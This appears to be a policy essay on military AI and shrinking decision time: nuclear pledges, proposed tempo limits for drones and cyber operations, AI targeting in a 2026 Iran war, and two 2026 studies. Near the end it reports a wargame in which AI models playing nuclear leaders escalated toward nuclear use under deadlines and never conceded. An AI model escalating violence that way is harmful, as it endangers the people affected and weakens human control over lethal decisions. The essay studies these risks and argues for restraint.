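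Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles, while several agencies in Washington share responsibility for it. That may make it easier for China to prepare a common position, though it doesn't mean China wants to slow down. In the same month, its state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.

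### AI as a way into nuclear talks

Perry World House is more optimistic about where these talks could lead. It says traditional nuclear diplomacy has stalled, and the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed final document, but worry about AI has brought governments together and already produced modest progress on nuclear risks. The centre thinks agreements may be easier to reach where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than in either field alone, and it has started a project to look for measures that Beijing, Washington and other nuclear powers might accept.

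Perry World House considers two of the sceptics' objections real but overstated: that AI changes too fast for diplomats, and that private companies develop much of it. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement would govern capabilities that change over years instead of months. Commercial development can even help, because some of the companies' standards and testing practices are already public, and governments can refer to those more easily than to secret military programmes.

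The centre's point about slow adoption is fair for nuclear command systems, which governments replace over decades, but less so for software that armies can update during a war. Its larger hope gained some support in September 2026, when China agreed to an AI incident channel with the United States even though the two countries still had no agreement on giving notice of missile launches. Talks about AI may let Chinese officials discuss the danger of accidents without discussing the size of their arsenal.

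However, the two governments have so far made progress only on a decision that neither leader wanted to delegate and a channel that neither has to use. That is weak evidence that the same talks could produce limits on missiles, which would require both to give something up. Governments may also take credit for reducing nuclear danger without changing how quickly anyone could fire, as politicians did with the detargeting pledge in the 1990s.

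### The minutes left to the human

None of the pledges changes the quantities that determine decision time. Human approval is an additional step, so a government that honours the pledge but plans to fire before the warheads land has to save time elsewhere, most obviously in the analysis that the human is supposed to rely on.

AI can shorten the time leaders have to decide in ways the pledges do not cover. Hypersonic gliders are not much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles, but AI Frontiers explains that they use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences. Defenders may therefore detect them later, and the essay estimates that leaders could have less than ten minutes. That is probably too pessimistic for a country whose satellites can detect the launch, but more realistic for one that depends on ground radar. The essay adds that hurried leaders tend to settle on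 the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, several of the most dangerous options came up in the early days, and American officials had time to reject them.

Su and colleagues warn that fear of a rival's AI can also lead a government to adopt launch on warning. This would not break the promise of human control, since a person would still give the order. China accepted the principle of human control in the same year that, according to the Pentagon, it moved closer to launch on warning.

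The United States and China could add a minimum decision time to their pledge. They might agree that nobody would order a nuclear launch based on a warning until people had checked the original sensor data and had a set number of minutes to discuss it. The pledge would then limit the pace of decisions as well as the use of AI. But if missiles were ten minutes away, a leader could keep the pledge only by being willing to let them land before ordering a launch.

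## Proposed limits on tempo for drones, cyber operations and AI-assisted targeting

A minimum decision time for nuclear launches would apply to a handful of leaders. Officers who direct drones, defend computer networks or approve target lists make far more decisions, often in seconds. Since 2025, Nobel laureates, researchers and advocacy groups have proposed ways to give both leaders and officers more time. Some proposals would slow events, while others would restrict the machine or its operator.

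### What the proposals would change

In July 2026, an assembly of more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders, adopted a declaration in Rome on AI and nuclear weapons. Nikita Gryazin reports in a commentary for the European Leadership Network that they called for meaningful human control, longer decision times, crisis communications, "fail-safe" reviews of nuclear forces, and a treaty against the reckless integration of AI into nuclear command systems. The Rome declaration built on a 2025 declaration from Chicago, in which Nobel laureates made more specific proposals for human control and for preserving decision time in a nuclear crisis.

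A government could endorse all of this and deliver only human control, which is much easier than changing missiles or war plans. Gryazin puts more emphasis on time. He wants to restore time for nuclear decisions with familiar measures, such as taking missiles off alert, testing hotlines regularly and keeping up military contacts, and to extend some of these measures to AI incidents and cyberattacks. His minimum standard for human control is that leaders should know when an assessment came from AI, be able to challenge its assumptions, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

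His proposal for notice of exercises with autonomous systems would adapt the Vienna Document, whose thresholds are based on numbers of troops, tanks and artillery. An exercise with a few hundred operators and thousands of drones would fall far below them. Governments would also have to decide what counts as autonomous, since the same drone may follow a pilot's commands in one exercise and its own software in the next. An observer could not tell the difference. A threshold based on the number of uncrewed craft would be easier to check than one based on their software.

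Another idea is an incidents agreement for autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 rules for American and Soviet warships. A ship's captain who sees an uncrewed boat approaching at 30 knots from 500 metres away has about 32 seconds before it arrives. If both navies programmed their boats to stay at least two kilometres from each other's ships, a captain would have more than two minutes after a boat crossed that limit. Both sides could measure the distance by radar without seeing any code. A navy that accepted a complaint could also correct every boat in its fleet with one software update, which it could not do with crews. But a government could order a dangerous approach and blame a malfunction, and it might be more willing to do so with no crew at risk.

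In 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force.

| Proposal | What would change | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Longer nuclear decision times | Readiness of missiles, war plans, communications | Tempo limit |
| Human control of nuclear decisions | What a machine may decide | Restriction on AI |
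| Notice of exercises with autonomous systems | What rivals know in advance | Tempo limit |
| Contact procedures for AI incidents | How soon rivals can explain an event | Tempo limit |
| Incidents agreement for autonomous craft | Distance between craft, and how they behave | Both |
| Five-second window for lethal force | The weapon and its operator | Restriction on AI |

### Five seconds for the operator

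ARI's rule would use up five seconds of whatever time the operator had, without slowing the enemy. For this reason, the proposal exempts defensive systems that have to react immediately and lets commanders waive the rule if they notify Congress. The exemption covers many of the cases in which an incoming weapon creates the time pressure, so the rule would mostly constrain forces that have chosen to move fast.

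ARI bases the choice of five seconds on research into how quickly people understand a changing scene. It says that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. One of the studies it cites tested drivers in a simulation of automated driving. Looking at a road is easier than deciding from sensor data whether a distant vehicle is military, so it is optimistic to conclude from this evidence that five seconds is enough. The figure is also hard to reconcile with ARI's claim that operators with ten seconds or less cannot process and override a machine's recommendation. ARI says the window is necessary for judgment but does not guarantee it, yet by its own account many operators would still be approving recommendations they could not assess.

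The second Patriot accident of 2003 shows how an added step can fail for reasons other than lack of time. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, the US Army kept its launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human action. An officer later ordered launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. The system was set to engage automatically once they were ready, and it fired. The officer either did not know about this setting or forgot it under pressure.

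A better argument for the five-second rule is that it would make human approval the default and require commanders to justify removing it. Congress could also check compliance. ARI wants each AI system to be certified before the Pentagon buys it, with a document listing its training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. A foreign rival would lack the access needed to check compliance, so the rule would not reassure China even if it restrained American forces.

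### A zone without launch-ready drones

Distance offers a way to slow drones that a rival could partly observe. Suppose that two states agree to keep all launch-ready attack drones at least 100 kilometres from a disputed line. A drone that flies at 200 kilometres an hour would need half an hour to reach the line from the edge of the zone:

*flight time = distance ÷ speed = 100 km ÷ 200 km/h = 30 minutes*

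Keeping drones back from the line would give troops near it half an hour's warning of an attack, instead of the few minutes they would have if a drone were launched from just across it. In that time, an officer could compare reports from several sensors, call the other side and send someone to look. The two drone forces would be 200 kilometres apart, so even a surprise attack on the other side's launch sites would take at least an hour to arrive.

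The defenders get the full half hour only if they detect the drone as it leaves the edge of the zone. Ground radar cannot see low-flying aircraft beyond the horizon, which is roughly:

*radar horizon in km = 4.1 × (√radar height + √drone height), with heights in metres*

A radar 20 metres above flat ground can detect a drone flying at 50 metres from about 47 kilometres away. A radar on the line would therefore give 14 minutes of warning. The states would need airborne radar, or sensors inside the zone, to recover the rest of the warning time.

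Faster weapons reduce the benefit much more.

| Weapon | Speed | Time to cross 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone | 200 km/h | 30 minutes |
| Jet-powered drone | 500 km/h | 12 minutes |
| Subsonic cruise missile | 900 km/h | 7 minutes |
| Short-range ballistic missile | Varies in flight | 2 to 3 minutes |

A ban on drones alone would encourage each side to put missiles or rocket artillery in the zone instead. The agreement would have to cover every weapon that could replace the drones, and it would begin to resemble the limits on tanks and artillery that Europe negotiated in 1990.

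Longer range weakens the zone. If the drones could fly only 20 kilometres, their launchers would have to drive 80 kilometres into the zone before the drones could hit anything on the line. At 60 kilometres an hour, that drive would take 80 minutes, and it might be visible. A drone with a range of several hundred kilometres can take off from a permitted base and fly straight to its target. The zone would prevent the short-range drones from attacking without a violation, but it would only delay the long-range drone.

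Concealment is the hardest problem. Satellites can photograph runways, hangars and large launch rails, and inspectors at a declared depot could see whether drones had warheads and fuel. But a small drone fits in a crate, and a crew can prepare it in minutes. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones it had hidden in trucks and driven close to the bases. A launcher hidden ten kilometres from the line would leave three minutes of warning. A truck could cross the whole zone in 100 minutes, between passes of a satellite that returns every three hours. Inspectors who arrived a day and a half after a request, as the Vienna Document allows, would be far too late.

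Spot checks of trucks and barns near the line would make large violations harder to hide, but they would also show the inspectors how the host had organised its border defences. Coe and Vaynman described this trade-off. The zone is therefore most plausible for large drones that need fixed equipment, or for a border where neither side expects to fight soon. Neither army would accept it on an active front, where small drones do much of the killing.

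Even so, the zone would be easier to verify than a rule about how the drones choose their targets, because an inspector who finds a fuelled drone 40 kilometres from the line has found a violation whatever software it carries. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check independently. Under the INF Treaty, for instance, inspectors used a sensor that measured neutrons from the warheads. They argue that AI has no comparable test, since methods for examining the inside of a neural network are not mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

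The zone might reduce delegation in border defence, where a commander with three minutes' warning has good reason to let a machine fire first. It would do little to reduce delegation to the drones themselves. According to ARI, the strongest military case for autonomy is that an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. That reason applies however much time a commander has, and the zone could strengthen it, because a drone that has to cross another 100 kilometres of jamming needs more ability to navigate and choose targets alone.

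### Cyber operations

No zone can separate rivals in cyberspace, because signals cross continents in a fraction of a second and a capital's computers are often no harder to reach than those at the border. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considered how AI might change each of 48 features that other scholars had attributed to cyber conflict. He presents his judgments as preliminary, but several bear directly on whether governments could slow cyber conflict.

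Many individual steps in a cyberattack, such as scanning a network or copying a file, already happen so quickly that AI can hardly speed them up. AI could shorten the slower technical work, including finding and repairing weaknesses in software and writing programs to exploit them. Decisions about whether to attack, whom to hit and what damage to risk take much longer, because officials have to reconcile the aims of different agencies and work out what their leaders want. Lohn expects these delays to last as long as people want to control what is done in their name. Even a very capable AI system would need information about what the people affected prefer, and they may disagree or not have said.

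A government can still remove much of the delay in cyber operations by letting machines decide. Lohn thinks governments may delegate these decisions to AI more because they fear what an adversary might gain by doing so than because the technology has improved. If he is right, governments create much of the time pressure in cyber conflict by choice, at least above the level of the individual attack. That should leave room for restraint, since no physical constraint forces a leader to answer an intrusion within minutes. But governments would also find it very difficult to reassure each other, because each would be reacting to a decision process it cannot see.

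The evidence for speeding up is strongest in routine cyber defence. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, cites an industry tracker of the average time between the announcement of a software weakness and the first known attack that uses it. The average fell below a month in 2025, then below a week and then a day in 2026. The author concludes that having a human review each repair can delay it long enough for attackers to strike first.

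The argument is persuasive for repairs to a country's own computers. Such repairs do not threaten rivals, and the owner can usually reverse a faulty one. But the argument does not justify letting a machine decide whether to strike back. Faster automatic repairs could give leaders more time to work out who was responsible, because they would have less damage to worry about. The article recommends distinguishing reversible from irreversible actions, and notes that autonomous repair of an isolated system is very different from autonomous killing.

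Limits on cyber operations are hard to verify at every stage. A government can build and test malicious software entirely on its own computers, where no satellite can see it. A rival that finds the software in its network may be unable to tell whether it is there to spy or to destroy. Lohn suggests that defenders might one day capture an AI program and question or test it to learn its purpose, but he notes that its owner could usually send it new instructions. An AI company could observe attackers who ran their operations on its servers, and rival governments might agree to have companies block terrorists. But those governments would be much less likely to accept such monitoring of their own forces, and an attacker could avoid it by running a model on its own machines.

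Lohn also expects AI to shorten the preparation for a cyberattack, such as exploring a network and leaving tools inside it, which sometimes gives the defender warning. But faster preparation could also give a government confident of breaking in quickly less reason to plant destructive software in peacetime, or to use it early in a crisis for fear that the defender will find it.

Nobody can slow the signal that carries a cyberattack, but officials would still get some warning from events outside the computers. A cyberattack between states usually accompanies a political dispute, and AI does not much accelerate public statements or troop movements. Notice of military exercises and limits on forces near a border would slow the surrounding crisis and could help officials judge whether an intrusion was the start of a war.

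Governments can do little to slow a cyber crisis except call the other side and be willing to wait. Waiting is easier for a country that can restore its power grid and military networks after an attack, just as survivable missiles let leaders ride out a strike. Lohn warns that adding AI to critical systems may weaken this ability to recover, because human operators now provide a barrier hackers cannot cross and can keep those systems running when computers fail.

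### Speed as an advantage in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces chose targets using the Maven Smart System, software that combines data from many sensors, identifies objects and presents possible targets to commanders. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites press reports that the system brought commanders in minutes information that had once taken hours or days. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

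Such a pace does not by itself prevent careful review, because many people can work at once, and staffing matters more. Before the war, 20 people in a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people each spent eight hours on review alone, each of 1,000 targets would get just under ten minutes of one person's time. With 2,000 people, each target would get 16 hours. These figures illustrate the scale and do not describe how the Americans organised their work in 2026. They do show that a force can lose time for review by cutting staff as well as by fighting faster, and a tempo limit would not reverse the staff cuts.

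A five-second pause per target would hardly have affected the campaign either. For 1,000 targets, the pauses would total 83 minutes, shared among all the operators on duty.

The United States had no obvious reason to give up this speed in negotiations, since Iran had no comparable system to slow down in return. American commanders also had a military reason to hurry. Mobile launchers that survive the first days can keep firing, and a longer review would have given Iran time to move or hide them.

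A bargain is more conceivable when the slower side has nuclear weapons. A fast conventional campaign against such a country could destroy radars, command posts and mobile missiles that it needs for nuclear retaliation, even if the attacker did not intend this. Its leaders might then use their nuclear weapons for fear of losing them. The faster side would therefore have a reason to slow down around those targets, and could promise not to attack them if the other side did the same. Persuading either side to slow the rest of the war would be harder. The faster side's advantage may also fade as other armies acquire similar tools. Ukraine already uses software to combine battlefield data and recommend actions, and other armies will learn from its experience.

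Mistakes could be another reason for restraint. One strike in the war hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek. US forces were using Maven in the campaign, and The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Maven was running Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic.

The software's role in choosing the school is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings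 by 26 November.

Whether a tempo limit would have helped depends on which explanation is right. If analysts had recent images but no time to compare them with the old record, a slower campaign might have saved the school. More time would not have helped if nobody had been assigned to make the comparison. If officers ignored a warning, the failure was one of command. Until the Pentagon publishes what happened, Minab is evidence that a fast, AI-assisted campaign can kill many children by mistake, but it cannot show that speed or AI was the cause.

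A similar dispute surrounds Lavender, Israeli targeting software used in Gaza, whose human reviewers reportedly had to keep up with its pace. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, giving each operator another hour would have changed little unless the commanders had also accepted less uncertainty.

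### Whether more time changes decisions

The case for every tempo limit rests on the assumption that people decide better when they have more time. Two studies from 2026 are relevant to it, though neither tested it directly.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer systems have since overtaken all three. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine of the 21 games had no deadline in the story and could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the winner was the player who held more territory when time ran out.

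Deadlines greatly changed GPT-5.2's behavior. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. Payne scored each action by its severity, with the first use of a nuclear weapon at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. The median of GPT-5.2's most severe action in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. It reached 1,000 in two games, but both times it had chosen a less severe action, which a rule simulating accidents then escalated.

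Under these deadlines, the models could reason as fully on the last turn as on the first, but they knew when they would lose. The games therefore tested what happens when an opportunity is about to close, not what happens when there is less time to think. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories. In one, the models read that the side striking first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would be annihilated, which would encourage escalation with or without a time limit.

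The result was less clear for the other models. Claude was about equally aggressive in both kinds of game, usually threatening the enemy's cities but never choosing all-out war. No model chose any of the eight concession options in any game, however many turns it had left. The results are weak evidence of how a government would behave, because there were only 21 games and the players were software, not leaders who can fear for their families.

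A tempo limit that begins or expires at a known moment in a crisis could, like a trading halt, give the losing side a reason to act just beforehand. This risk is an argument for avoiding such limits.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile by comparing their wings and tails with a guide. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each picture. They then received advice that they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

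The researchers mainly measured automation bias, which here meant following wrong advice from the AI when people could have seen the right answer for themselves. Cadets made this error in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those with correct advice, and the public in 9.0 percent. Counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimated rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

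Cadets and the public both rejected correct recommendations from the AI in about 45 percent of trials. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when told that the AI had been thoroughly tested and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way, while the public responded almost the same way in both cases.

Even with only seconds to decide, most of the cadets did not defer to a machine that was wrong. This is encouraging for those who think training can keep human control meaningful when time is short. But the researchers could not show that training caused the difference, and the cadets were already better at the task in practice rounds. Matching the shape of a wing is also much simpler than judging whether a building is still a barracks, and nobody in the experiment was tired, frightened or working through hundreds of targets.

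The study cannot show what effect more time would have had. The rounds with seven-second and ten-second limits also differed in difficulty, and the researchers did not report a separate effect of time. A direct test would give trained officers the same targets and the same faulty advice, and vary only the time they had to decide.
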